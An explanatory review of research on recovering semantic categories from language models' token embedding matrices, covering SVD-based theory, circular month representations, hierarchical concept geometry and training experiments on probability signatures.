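# Recovering semantic categories from the token embedding matrices of language models

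## Token embeddings and what it means to find a category in them

A language model computes with numbers, so it first replaces each token (unit of text) in its input with a vector, called the token's embedding. These embeddings are the rows of a stored table, the embedding matrix. Training sets the values in this table, and they stay fixed afterwards. Tokens in the same category, such as months, animals or past-tense verbs, often have similar embeddings, so a researcher can find the category from the table alone, without giving the model any text. Older methods such as latent semantic analysis and word2vec also produced word vectors in which researchers could look for such categories.

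A claim to have found the months in an embedding table may mean that their twelve rows lie close together, that one direction separates them from all other rows, or that they share a pattern of plus and minus signs. A table can meet one of these criteria without meeting another.

### Tokens and the two tables

Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, describe tokens as the substrings into which a model splits its input and from which it builds its output. A separate program, the tokenizer, fixes the list of tokens before training. A common algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the list reaches a size the designers chose. It does not take meaning into account. A common word usually gets a token of its own (in fact several, since "run", "Run" and "run" with a space before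 it are different strings), while a rare surname is split into pieces. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, studied two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, and counted 28,000 full words and word starts among 50,688 entries. The rest are continuations of words.

The embedding matrix has V rows, one for each token, and d columns, where d is the width, or the number of coordinates in each vector. The unembedding matrix, at the other end of the model, is also V × d (some papers transpose it). The model takes the dot product of each of its rows with the final vector h to get one score per token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. So a row of the embedding matrix encodes what a token contributes as context, while a row of the unembedding matrix encodes the contexts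 in which the model predicts that token.

GPT-2 and Gemma use one table for both input and output, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 use two. Qwen3 shares the table in its models up to 4 billion parameters and separates it from 8 billion. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that a shared table resembles an output table more than an input table. They compared a version of OLMo-1B that has a shared table with another that has two. They fitted the best linear map between the shared table and each separate one, then measured the cosine similarity of matching rows (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). The average similarity was 0.719 with the output table and 0.525 with the input table. This seems to be because, early in training, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared table comes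 from the output side. The two OLMo versions had somewhat different training data, but GPT-Neo and Pythia gave the same ordering.

A category found in a shared table therefore mostly reflects how the model predicts output tokens. When a model has separate input and output tables, results from one don't necessarily hold for the other. In the OLMo version with separate tables, the similarity between input and output rows was only 0.574 even after the linear fit.

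Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) collected the dimensions of 23 open model families in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*. The table below gives the dimensions for seven of them and, for comparison, the small Pythia-70m from *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Rows (V) | Width (d) | Numbers in one table (millions) | Rows per coordinate |
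|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 50,304 | 512 | 26 | 98 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100,278 | 4,096 | 411 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 201,088 | 2,880 | 579 | 70 |
| Phi-4-mini | 200,064 | 3,072 | 615 | 65 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 248,320 | 2,560 | 636 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,208 | 2,560 | 671 | 102 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 129,280 | 7,168 | 927 | 18 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 202,048 | 5,120 | 1,034 | 39 |

DeepSeek V4 keeps its predecessor's vocabulary. Its embedding table has 129,280 rows and a width of 4,096 in NVIDIA's default configuration, and the technical note *DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives a width of 7,168 for the larger Pro version. Row counts slightly overstate vocabulary size. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 tokens for gpt-oss, but that model's embedding table has about a thousand more rows. The extra rows are presumably reserved or padding, and anyone looking for categories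 should drop them first.

Within a model family, the vocabulary hardly changes as models grow, but the embeddings get wider. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists nine OPT models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all with 50,272 tokens. In the Pythia family, the width rises from 512 at 70 million parameters to 2,560 at 2.8 billion, so each token's embedding has five times as many coordinates. It is an open question whether a category then takes up more directions or the added dimensions encode other distinctions, and the sizes alone cannot settle it.

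### What a fixed table can hold

Most work on the internals of language models studies activations, the vectors that arise while a model processes a particular text. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, give two reasons to study embedding matrices as well. First, each row belongs to a known token, which makes directions easier to interpret than they are deep inside the network. Second, the rows are weights, so the model uses the same row in every text where its token appears, whereas a finding about activations holds for the prompts that somebody chose. The analysis also doesn't require running the model, only the matrix file and some linear algebra.

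A row in the embedding matrix cannot depend on context, so the token "May" has the same vector whether it is the month, the surname or the auxiliary verb that begins a question. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the initial embedding as just a starting point, which later layers change according to the surrounding words. The matrix also has no single row for a word or name that the tokenizer splits. A name split into three tokens has three rows, none of which represents the person. Kozlowski and colleagues had human ratings for 360 words and dropped 59 because they were not single tokens. Single-token words tend to be common, so what researchers know about categories in the embedding matrix mostly concerns common words.

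### Directions, signs and clusters

A *direction* is a vector of length 1, and a token's score on it is the dot product of the token's embedding and the direction. On a flat map, a direction is a compass bearing, and a town's score on the north-east direction is how far north-east it lies. To build a direction for kind versus cruel, Kozlowski and colleagues take ten pairs of antonyms, subtract the negative word's vector from the positive word's in each pair, scale each difference to length 1, and average the results.

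*Centring* subtracts the average row from every row. Two tokens at (10, 1) and (10, −1), for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which suggests near-synonyms, but all of the likeness comes from the 10 they share. The average is (10, 0), so after subtraction the tokens sit at (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. The effect is milder in real tables. In the output tables that Kadav and colleagues measured, the average row accounts for 3.4% of the sum of squared entries in Gemma 3, 14.2% in Qwen3.5 and 16.4% in Phi-4-mini. They also point out that centring an output table leaves the model's predictions unchanged, because subtracting one vector a from every row lowers every score by the same amount, a · h, and softmax responds only to differences between scores. (Models that transform the scores nonlinearly before softmax, such as Gemma 4, need a correction.) Centring the input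 table may change the predictions.

*Singular value decomposition* (SVD) writes the table as a product W = PΣQᵀ. The columns of Q are perpendicular directions, Σ holds a size for each in decreasing order, and P gives the tokens' positions along them. If the tokens formed a cloud shaped like a flattened rugby ball, the first direction would run along its length, the second across its breadth, and the third through its thickness. *Principal components* are the directions that SVD gives after centring. Without centring, the first direction may mostly point from the origin to the middle of the cloud. The directions are ordered by how widely the tokens spread along them, and twelve months among 50,000 tokens contribute so little spread that a direction for them may come far down the list.

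A *sign pattern* keeps only whether each value is positive or negative. The signs of p coordinates divide the space into 2^p regions, called orthants, and some methods treat each orthant as a cluster. Sixteen coordinates give 65,536 orthants, more than Pythia has tokens. A method can take signs along singular directions or from the raw coordinates as the model stores them. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses the raw coordinates. It reduces each token to one bit per coordinate and keeps the coordinates whose sign best separates a few example tokens from the full vocabulary. It reads these bits after a layer of the network has processed the token without context, so it gives only indirect evidence about the embedding table. Signs also depend on centring. Adding the same vector to every row of the output table doesn't change the model's predictions, but a large enough shift flips signs,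 so a sign in an uncentred output table may reflect nothing that the model does.

*Clustering* looks for clumps of tokens instead of directions. The k-means method places k centres, assigns each token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It tends to find compact, roughly round groups, so it may miss a group that forms a long thin strip beside another strip, even though a single direction across the strips would separate them perfectly.

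We can grade any score that ranks tokens by its *AUC*, the probability that a random member of the category outranks a random non-member. Suppose two months score 3 and 2 on some direction, and three other words score 2.5, 1 and 0. The month scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a month and another word, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A high AUC can be misleading for small categories. With 50,000 tokens, an AUC of 0.99 still means that about 500 other tokens rank above a given month on average.

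### Local and distributed codes

In a *local code*, one or a few coordinates identify a category, whereas in a *distributed code*, a category is a pattern over many coordinates, each of which also helps represent other categories. Kozlowski and colleagues give an example of a distributed code in which a neuron is associated with both "car" and "cat", and only its combination with other neurons determines which is meant. They trace the idea to Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who saw overlap between related concepts as an advantage because what a network learns about one carries over to the other.

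The distinction depends on the axes. Put four categories at the compass points of a plane and rotate everything by 45 degrees, which sends (x, y) to (0.71x − 0.71y, 0.71x + 0.71y):

| Category | Before | After | Signs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | + + |
| B | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | − + |
| C | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | − − |
| D | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) | + − |

Before the rotation, only A has a first coordinate above 0.5, so that coordinate alone identifies it, which makes this a local code. After the rotation, A shares its first coordinate with D and its second with B, so both are needed to identify it. The rotation doesn't change any distances. A and B are still 1.41 apart, and k-means with the same starting centres finds the same clusters. There is also still a direction, now diagonal, on which A scores 1 and the others score 0 or less.

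The rotation has the opposite effect on signs. Before it, A's second coordinate is zero, so its sign would be noise for real tokens scattered around that point, but afterwards each category fills its own orthant. A claim that a category "sits in three coordinates" or "has a sign pattern" therefore needs to specify the axes, while a claim about distances or separating directions does not. Experiments are needed to determine whether training gives the stored axes any special role.

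### Meaning, frequency, script and spelling

A tight group of rows in the embedding table is not necessarily a semantic category. The model receives token numbers, not letters, and the rows start out random, so every group must come from how tokens are used in text. But tokens can be used similarly in several ways at once, and not all of these involve meaning.

Frequency is the most pervasive non-semantic influence on token embeddings. Papadimitriou and Prince tracked the embedding matrix through training and found that distances between rows increasingly align with frequency rank. Among the thousand most common words, only the top hundred lost all trace of their random starting values, so the rows for rarer words still contain some of the initial noise. Function words such as "the" and "of" are also frequent, and the researchers concede that they cannot separate the effect of frequency from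 that of being a function word.

Token embeddings in multilingual models strongly reflect script. *UNKs Everywhere* (2020) ran k-means on token vectors and got five clusters of mainly Latin-script tokens, two of mainly Chinese ones, and others that mixed Cyrillic, Arabic and Indian scripts. *Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (2023) predicted a token's writing system from its vector with high accuracy in mT5-XL and XLM-R-XL.

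The role of spelling is harder to judge. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, looked up the nearest neighbours of "run" in six models of 135 million to 671 billion parameters and found mostly variants of "run" with a capital letter, a space or a punctuation mark. "Running", "runner" and "ran" were not among the nearest. Shravan proposes a replacement for the learned table and so has a reason to emphasize its shortcomings, though the pattern held in all six models. It is unclear whether the pattern reflects spelling, because "Run" and "run" also mean the same thing and occur in similar contexts. Papadimitriou and Prince report a seemingly contrary result in Pythia, where the pairs that moved toward each other most late in training were rare technical nouns and their plurals. They interpret this as a side effect of learning what the nouns mean.

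To attribute a category's distinctness to its meaning, we have to compare it with tokens that match it in other respects. For the months, these would be capitalised English words of similar frequency, such as surnames or cities. The whole vocabulary is a poor comparison because it contains fragments and Chinese characters, which make almost any group of English words look distinct.

Three questions follow for any claimed category:

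1. Is the group there, on tokens that played no part in finding it?
2. Is it a group by meaning, or would frequency, script or spelling produce it anyway?
3. How many directions does it take, and does the number grow with the width?

Held-out tokens matter because it is easy to find false categories in a table with many columns. Suppose a table of 50,000 rows and 512 columns is filled with random numbers of variance 1, and twelve rows are picked arbitrarily. Along the direction of their average, the twelve will score around 6.5, while the highest of the other rows will reach a little over 4. The direction separates the twelve almost perfectly even though they have nothing in common, and a thirteenth "member" left out of the average would score no better than chance. The number of directions needed depends on which property of the category is being recovered. One direction may separate the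 months from other words, but showing their order around the year as a circle takes two.

Some evidence comes from mathematical analyses that derive groups from the statistics of text. *Context Staircase* (2026) summarised what follows each token in a corpus of 36 billion tokens, and colours, family roles, countries and programming languages formed separate groups in these summaries, without any trained embedding. Training experiments save the embedding table at intervals and record when groups appear. For finished models, researchers examine the table's singular vectors, the signs of its raw coordinates, or its coordinates on new axes found by independent component analysis, which seeks axes that are as statistically independent as possible. Human judgements provide an outside standard, such as the survey used by Kozlowski and colleagues, in which people rated words on scales such as kind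 to cruel.

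## Theory: how next-token prediction puts categories into the table

Latent semantic analysis (1990) starts with a table of counts, with a row for each word and a column for each document. It applies SVD to the table and keeps only the directions with the largest singular values, so words that occur in similar documents get similar vectors. "Doctor" and "physician" can get similar vectors even if no document contains both, because both occur alongside "patient" and "hospital".

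Word2vec, from 2013, trains a small network to predict which words occur near each other. It never builds a table of counts, but in 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that its skip-gram version approximates such a table anyway. The table's entries are based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur near each other and how often they would by chance. A ratio of 3 gives a PMI of log 3, or about 1.1. Word2vec gives each word two vectors, one as a word and one as a neighbour. With enough coordinates, training makes the dot product of one word's first vector and another's second vector equal to their PMI minus a constant.

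A language model predicts the next token from all the text before it, so the columns of its implicit table are contexts instead of documents or neighbouring words. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) derives what that table contains. The W in the derivation is the unembedding matrix, so the result applies to output embedding tables and, less directly, to shared ones, but not to separate input tables.

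### The support matrix and its singular vectors

The derivation begins with a list of the m distinct contexts in the training text. The *support matrix* S has a row for each of the V tokens and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context and 0 otherwise.

Although the model learns to match probabilities, the theory can ignore how often a token follows a context, because if training goes on for long enough, the scores depend almost entirely on which tokens follow the context at all. Suppose that "dog" follows some context 90% of the time, "cat" 10%, and "rose" never. To match the first two probabilities, the model must score "dog" above "cat" by log 9, or about 2.2, and that gap can then stop growing. But the softmax function never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the score of "rose" down relative to the others, and the gap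 of 2.2 eventually becomes negligible by comparison.

The next step is to centre each column by subtracting its average, which gives the *centred support matrix*, S̃. If n of the V tokens follow a context, each 1 in its column becomes 1 − n/V and each 0 becomes −n/V. As with an output table, centring removes no information relevant to the predictions.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis then replace most of the network with the unconstrained features model. A real transformer computes a context's vector h from the tokens in the context. In the simplified model, the optimiser adjusts each h directly, as if it were a separate set of parameters. The m context vectors form the columns of a matrix H, and the scores are WH. A small penalty on the squared entries of W and H keeps them finite. They analyse the limit as this penalty shrinks to zero, which stands in for training indefinitely. They also assume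 that the width d is at least V.

Under these assumptions, W and H grow forever but their directions settle. If the SVD of the limiting scores, after rescaling, is PΣQᵀ, the two matrices approach

W ∝ P Σ^½ R and H ∝ Rᵀ Σ^½ Qᵀ,

where RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so R cancels in the product WH. The square roots appear because the penalty is smallest when W and H share each singular value equally. S̃ then stands in for the limiting scores. The proof of this last step covers only certain symmetric cases, and experiments support it in others.

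Column k of P therefore gives the tokens' positions along direction k, and column k of Q gives the contexts' positions along it. In the model's d-dimensional space, the direction is a weighted average of the token vectors, with the entries of column k of P as weights. Kozlowski and colleagues similarly average differences between antonyms, but here the SVD determines the words and the weights.

The theory doesn't determine R, because rotating every token vector and every context vector in the same way changes neither the scores nor the penalty. It therefore predicts distances and singular directions, but not raw coordinates. If a category is confined to a few raw coordinates of a real table, the cause must be something the theory leaves out.

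### An example with four words

Suppose the vocabulary is "dog", "cat", "rose" and "oak", and there are four contexts, each of which describes an organism that the next word names. The support matrix is:

| | breathes | photosynthesises | barks | has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| oak | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(In this toy world only animals breathe.) Centring subtracts 0.5 from the first two columns and 0.25 from the last two. The row for "dog" becomes (0.5, −0.5, 0.75, −0.25) and the row for "cat" becomes (0.5, −0.5, −0.25, −0.25). The centred matrix has three non-zero singular values, and the words have these positions on the corresponding directions:

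| | Direction 1 (σ = 1.618) | Direction 2 (σ = 0.707) | Direction 3 (σ = 0.618) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| cat | +0.37 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| rose | −0.60 | +0.50 | −0.37 |
| oak | −0.37 | −0.50 | +0.60 |

The first direction separates animals from plants, although the data contains no animal or plant labels. It separates the contexts in the same way, with "breathes" at +0.60, "barks" at +0.37, and their plant counterparts at −0.60 and −0.37.

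The second direction separates "dog" and "rose", which each have a context that no other word follows, from "cat" and "oak", which don't. This is a real regularity in the data, but people wouldn't call it a category. A word's signs on the first two directions still identify it: "dog" is (+, +), "cat" is (+, −), "rose" is (−, +) and "oak" is (−, −). Zhao and Thrampoulidis therefore look for categories in combinations of signs instead of single directions. In their own, larger set of organisms, though, the second direction does match a category, separating mammals from other animals.

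Multiplying each column by the square root of its singular value gives the predicted word vectors, up to rotation and overall scale. "Cat" is then at a distance of 1.17 from "dog" and 1.34 from "oak". The difference is small because "cat" and "oak" both lack a context of their own.

### Which distinctions the model learns first

It is hard to analyse how training proceeds under cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use, because the singular directions affect each other. Zhao and Thrampoulidis therefore derive learning times for a square loss, the sum of the squared entries of S̃ − WH. They also assume that W and H start very small and aligned with the singular vectors of S̃. These simplifications turn the problem into one that Andrew Saxe and others solved in 2013 for two-layer linear networks.

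Each direction now develops independently. Let s be the current singular value of WH on a direction whose final value is σ. With a suitable unit of time, s changes at the rate 2s(σ − s). While s is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2σ, and it levels off as it approaches σ. If s starts at e^(−2δ), it becomes large after a time of roughly δ/σ. When time is measured in units of δ, the growth approaches a sudden jump at T = 1/σ as the starting value shrinks towards zero.

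In the four-word example, the animal–plant direction appears at time 0.62, and the other two appear at 1.41 and 1.62. If training stopped at time 1, the model would distinguish animals from plants but not a dog from a cat.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis looked for the same coarse-to-fine order in a 2-layer transformer of width 128, which computes its context vectors in the usual way. The training sentences had the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By epoch 20, the model had learned to separate animals from plants. It learned finer classes, such as organisms that live in water or reproduce with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200. So the order can also appear in a real transformer, at least with a small artificial vocabulary that fits easily into 128 dimensions.

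Models learn broad meanings first because those distinctions have larger singular values, not because they are broad. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained an image classifier on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. It could tell the common digits apart by step 13 but still confused the rare ones at step 55, even though no digit is a broader concept than another. In a related case, they weighted the examples to make all singular values equal, and the model learned every distinction at the same time.

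A singular value measures how strongly the data as a whole supports a distinction. The distinction between animals and plants has a large singular value because it shows up across many words and contexts. The distinction between frequent and rare tokens can have a large one for the same reason, which is consistent with Papadimitriou and Prince's finding that distances in the table increasingly follow frequency.

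### Why months form a circle

The support matrix explains why months should be near each other, but not why they should be in order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the order from a symmetry in word co-occurrence.

They start from a table M\* with a row and a column for each word. Its entries are 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is again how many times more often than chance two words occur near each other. Each entry is close to the PMI when r is near 1, but it always lies between −2 and 2, while the PMI of two words that never occur near each other is minus infinity. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec approximately learns the top d eigenvectors of M\*, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. (Eigenvectors take the place of singular vectors here because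 the rows and columns of M\* stand for the same words.) The shape of the embeddings can therefore be predicted from M\*.

Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. December and January should have the same entry as May and June. A smaller version with four seasons shows what follows. Suppose the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones:

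| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The largest eigenvalue, 2.2, belongs to a direction on which all four seasons score the same, and centring removes this direction. The next two directions share an eigenvalue of 0.8. One contrasts winter with summer, and the other spring with autumn. Plotted on these two axes, the seasons are evenly spaced around a circle in calendar order.

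For the twelve months of the year, the same symmetry produces pairs of sine and cosine waves. The first pair completes one cycle per year and places the months around a circle. Later pairs complete two or more cycles, and their amplitudes are smaller if co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the distance between months.

Because the two eigenvalues in a pair are equal, any rotation of the pair is an equally good solution. The seasons could land on the diagonals instead, with different signs. In a real table, noise determines the rotation. The theory therefore predicts the circle, but not the sign pattern of any particular month.

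Any list of years has a beginning and an end, so the years form an open curve. The coordinates are again waves, but their frequencies are not whole numbers. In vectors that the researchers computed from Wikipedia, the curve from 1700 to 2020 has kinks at the two world wars. The symmetry fails there because so many articles discuss those years.

The theory also bounds the squared error of reading a position from the first r directions with a linear formula. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/r for a sequence such as years and as 1/√r for places on a map. Two directions show the overall shape, but more are needed to tell 1913 from 1914.

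The circle doesn't depend on the months occurring near each other. Karkada and colleagues reset every month–month entry of M\* to the value for chance and computed vectors with 1,000 coordinates for 25,000 words. Eleven months still formed a circle in the correct order. (They left "May" out of the analysis because of its other meanings.)

The proposed explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". The eigenvalues for the yearly wave grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion affects only 144 entries. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

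The evidence from language models is less direct. Karkada and colleagues found a similar circle in Gemma 2 2B, but in activations from prompts such as "The month of the year is January". These prompts also provide context that distinguishes the month "May" from the word's other meanings.

### How a taxonomy produces nested splits

In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the same approach to "is-a" relations, such as an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They measure the distance between two words by counting the steps between them in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in such a hierarchy. In Wikipedia, the average entry of M\* falls roughly exponentially with this distance. Their theory assumes that the entry depends only on this distance.

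In one example tree, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Swapping the whole plant and animal branches changes no distance within or between them, so M\* stays the same. Its eigenvectors can therefore take two forms. Some depend only on a word's level in the tree. The others contrast the two branches below one node and are zero outside those branches.

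Nava and Wyart prove that all words have the same sign on the direction with the largest eigenvalue, and that the next leading directions separate broad categories first, then narrower ones. For this tree, they fit each matrix entry as 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance). With that formula, the seven-word matrix has eigenvalues of 3.47 for the same-sign direction, 2.71 for plant against animal, and 1.80 each for flower against tree and bird against fish.

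The last two contrasts have equal singular values, so SVD may return mixtures of them. One such mixture puts "flower" and "bird" on one side and "tree" and "fish" on the other. So even in a perfect hierarchy, a single direction can group words that share no category. The plane that contains both contrasts is still well defined, so Nava and Wyart compare whole sets of leading directions instead of matching them one by one.

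They tested the prediction on many trees of 15 nouns, using both word2vec-style vectors and the unembedding matrix of Gemma 2B. In both, the leading directions matched the theory better than they did after the vectors were shuffled among the words. The Gemma result is direct evidence about a language model's table, but the sample included only single-token nouns, excluded ambiguous cases, and used trees in which every node above the lowest level has exactly two branches. The proof requires symmetric trees, and the full WordNet hierarchy is not symmetric.

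Kiho Park and others argued that a model benefits from making the difference between "bird" and "animal" perpendicular to the direction for "animal", because it could then change one kind of animal into another without affecting whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart obtain nearly perpendicular directions from co-occurrence alone, and conclude that the geometry doesn't arise because it is useful. Their result shows that usefulness isn't needed to produce the geometry, but a model could still benefit from the geometry, and training could reinforce it.

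### How the assumptions compare

Two tokens are similar in the support matrix S if they can follow the same contexts, as "December" and "August" can, and similar in M\* if they occur near each other, as "December" and "ski" do. S therefore probably favours grammatical classes, and M\* topics. A single accidental occurrence also counts as much in S as a thousand regular ones, whereas M\* measures how far a pair's co-occurrence departs from chance.

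Zhao and Thrampoulidis make strong assumptions about the model but assume very little about language. The theory of circles and hierarchies uses a much simpler model, in which words have no context beyond their neighbours, and makes the strong assumption that one distance controls co-occurrence in language. It can therefore predict an exact shape, but only for sets of words that satisfy the assumption.

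The accounts also differ in scale. The singular vectors of S̃ concern the whole vocabulary, while the circle and the nested splits come from analysing a dozen or so rows by themselves. Finding a circle among the months therefore doesn't mean that any of the first hundred singular directions of the full table is related to months.

### Where real models depart from the theory

The theory's most obvious gap is that it assumes d is at least V, when real models have many more tokens than coordinates. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that such a model learns the d distinctions with the largest singular values and drops the rest. A small synthetic test with d = 3 and square loss showed this, as expected, since keeping the largest singular values gives the best rank-d approximation of a matrix under square loss. Zhao and Thrampoulidis give no corresponding proof for cross-entropy. If they are right,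 narrow models are most likely to lose small categories, because few words and contexts support them.

The free context vectors are also a problem, because most long contexts in a large corpus occur only once and so have only one next token. Suppose we split "breathes" in the four-word example into two longer contexts, one followed only by "dog" and the other only by "cat", and do the same for "photosynthesises". Every column of S now contains a single 1. The predicted vectors no longer contain the animal category, since "dog" is no closer to "cat" than to "oak". The largest singular direction instead contrasts "dog" with "rose", the two words that have the most contexts.

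Short contexts prevent this from happening completely, because the model also learns to predict a token after each shorter stretch of text, and many tokens can follow the same few words. Unlike the simplified model, a transformer computes similar vectors for contexts with similar wording, so it can treat the two sentences about breathing as related even though they share no next token. The theory leaves this out, so it probably underestimates how strongly a real model groups words. It also doesn't specify which contexts the network will treat as similar.

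The derivation also assumes that training continues indefinitely, so that score gaps between possible and impossible tokens become far larger than all others. If training stops earlier, the gap of 2.2 between "dog" and "cat" is not negligible by comparison, so the table will reflect how often tokens follow a context as well as whether they do.

The formula for learning times depends on square loss and specially aligned starting values. Zhao and Thrampoulidis repeated the square-loss experiment from random starting values and saw similar behaviour. Under cross-entropy, the singular values never settle, but in their simulations the ones that were largest at the end still started growing first. These results give some support for the learning order outside the proof, but the exact 1/σ timing does not apply to cross-entropy.

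## Training experiments: when categories form and whether the model needs them

The theory of Zhao and Thrampoulidis doesn't cover separate input tables. To see how categories get into an input table, researchers have trained small models on data with known statistics and tracked larger models through training.

### Probability signatures

A *probability signature* is a list of conditional probabilities that describes how a token occurs in the training data. *Probability Signature* (Yao and Xu, 2025) defines several for tasks in which a model reads a few tokens and predicts one answer. The *label signature* of an input token gives the probability of each answer when that token is in the input. The *co-occurrence signature* gives the probability that each other token is in the same input. A combined signature gives the co-occurrence probabilities separately for each answer. Researchers can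 compute all of these by counting, before training starts.

To test whether signatures determine how the rows are arranged, Yao and Xu devised three addition tasks. Each input consists of a key and two "anchors" between 11 and 20, and the answer is their sum. The model receives the numbers as arbitrary tokens, so nothing tells it that 12 lies between 11 and 13. The tasks differ in which signature could reveal this:

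| Task | Keys | Answers | Simplest signature that differs between anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 101–140 | 123–171 with anchor 11, 132–180 with anchor 20 | Label |
| Addition with fixed answers | 70–118 with anchor 11, 61–109 with anchor 20 | 101–140 | Co-occurrence |
| Modular addition | 101–140 | 101–140 | Combined |

In modular addition, sums wrap around to stay between 101 and 140, so every anchor occurs equally often with every key and every answer. The anchors differ only in which keys go with which answers. For example, with key 101, anchor 11 gives answers between 104 and 113, and anchor 20 gives answers between 113 and 122.

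Yao and Xu trained two models of width 200, one linear and one feed-forward, on 50,000 examples of each task. The linear model adds up the input vectors and multiplies the sum by the output table. The feed-forward network first applies a function that sets negative numbers to zero. In plain addition, the anchors' rows quickly fell into numerical order, with similarity decreasing as the difference between two anchors grew. With fixed answers, the same order took more steps to appear. In modular addition, the linear model failed to learn the task, and its anchor rows all came to point in nearly the same direction. The feed-forward network learned the task and put the anchors in order, but this also took longer.

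The gradient accounts for these differences. Write e_α for the input row of token α and u_ν for the output row of answer ν. On each example, gradient descent on the linear model moves e_α towards the output row of the correct answer and away from an average of all output rows, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Over the whole training set, the first part adds up to

r_α Σ_ν P(ν | α) u_ν,

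where r_α is the frequency of α. The probabilities P(ν | α) are the label signature, so tokens with similar label signatures get pushed in similar directions.

Suppose that "Monday" comes before "morning" 60% of the time and before "night" 40%, that "Tuesday" comes before each of them 50% of the time, and that "ten" always comes before "metres". If the output rows for "morning", "night" and "metres" are perpendicular and equally long, the pushes on "Monday" and "Tuesday" have a cosine similarity of 0.98, while the push on "ten" is perpendicular to both. The two weekdays are pushed in nearly the same direction, although they never occur together in this example.

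The co-occurrence signature appears in the second part because the model's probabilities depend on the other tokens in the input. Its effect is weak at first because the formula multiplies it by both tables, whose entries start small, and divides it by the vocabulary size. This explains the delay in the task with fixed answers. The combined signature appears only if the model has a nonlinear function, which explains why the linear model couldn't tell the anchors apart in modular addition.

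Output rows follow a mirror-image rule, in which u_ν moves towards the average input row of the tokens that lead to ν. In modular addition, the output rows formed a ring, with 140 next to 101. (The derivation describes plain gradient descent, whereas the actual runs used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update, so the formulas are only a guide to what happened.)

A language model is trained to predict the next token. A transformer adds the results of its layers to the current token's vector, so part of the gradient reaches that token's embedding row directly. This part depends on which tokens come next, and the corresponding part for an output row depends on which tokens come just before. Yao and Xu trained 12-layer models of width 512, using the Qwen2.5 design, on five collections of text. Among the 10,000 most frequent tokens in each collection, similarities between rows matched similarities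 between next-token signatures best for pairs with very similar rows, which are the pairs that matter most for finding categories.

In a collection of maths problems, the tokens "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" had similar embedding rows. They serve as denominators and usually come before "\*" or ")". The token "/e" is spelled like them but never occurred in the collection, and its row was not similar to theirs, so the group came from usage rather than spelling.

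### Simple statistics before complex ones

*Context Staircase*, a follow-up by Yao, Xu and Liangkai Hang, sorts signatures by how many context tokens they involve. The zeroth-order signature is the label signature. The first-order signature gives the joint probability of an answer and one other token in the context, and each higher order adds another token.

If the vectors start small, the rows reflect the low orders first. Suppose a network adds two input vectors and its nonlinear function contains linear and squared terms. The square of e_α + e_β contains the product of e_α and e_β, so part of the gradient for e_α has e_β as a factor. If the entries of e_β are around 0.01, that part is about a hundredth as large as the part from the linear term. In general, starting values with a standard deviation of d^(−γ) shrink the order-m part by a factor of about d^(−mγ). For a width of 1,024 and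 γ = 0.8, the factor is 1/256 for the first order and 1/65,536 for the second. As the vectors grow during training, the higher orders catch up.

This order of learning depends on the starting values, unlike the order by singular value that Zhao and Thrampoulidis derived. The proof requires γ to be above ½. Yao and Xu's earlier language models started with γ at exactly ½, and their rows still came to match the next-token signatures. That study didn't test whether the models learned more complex statistics later.

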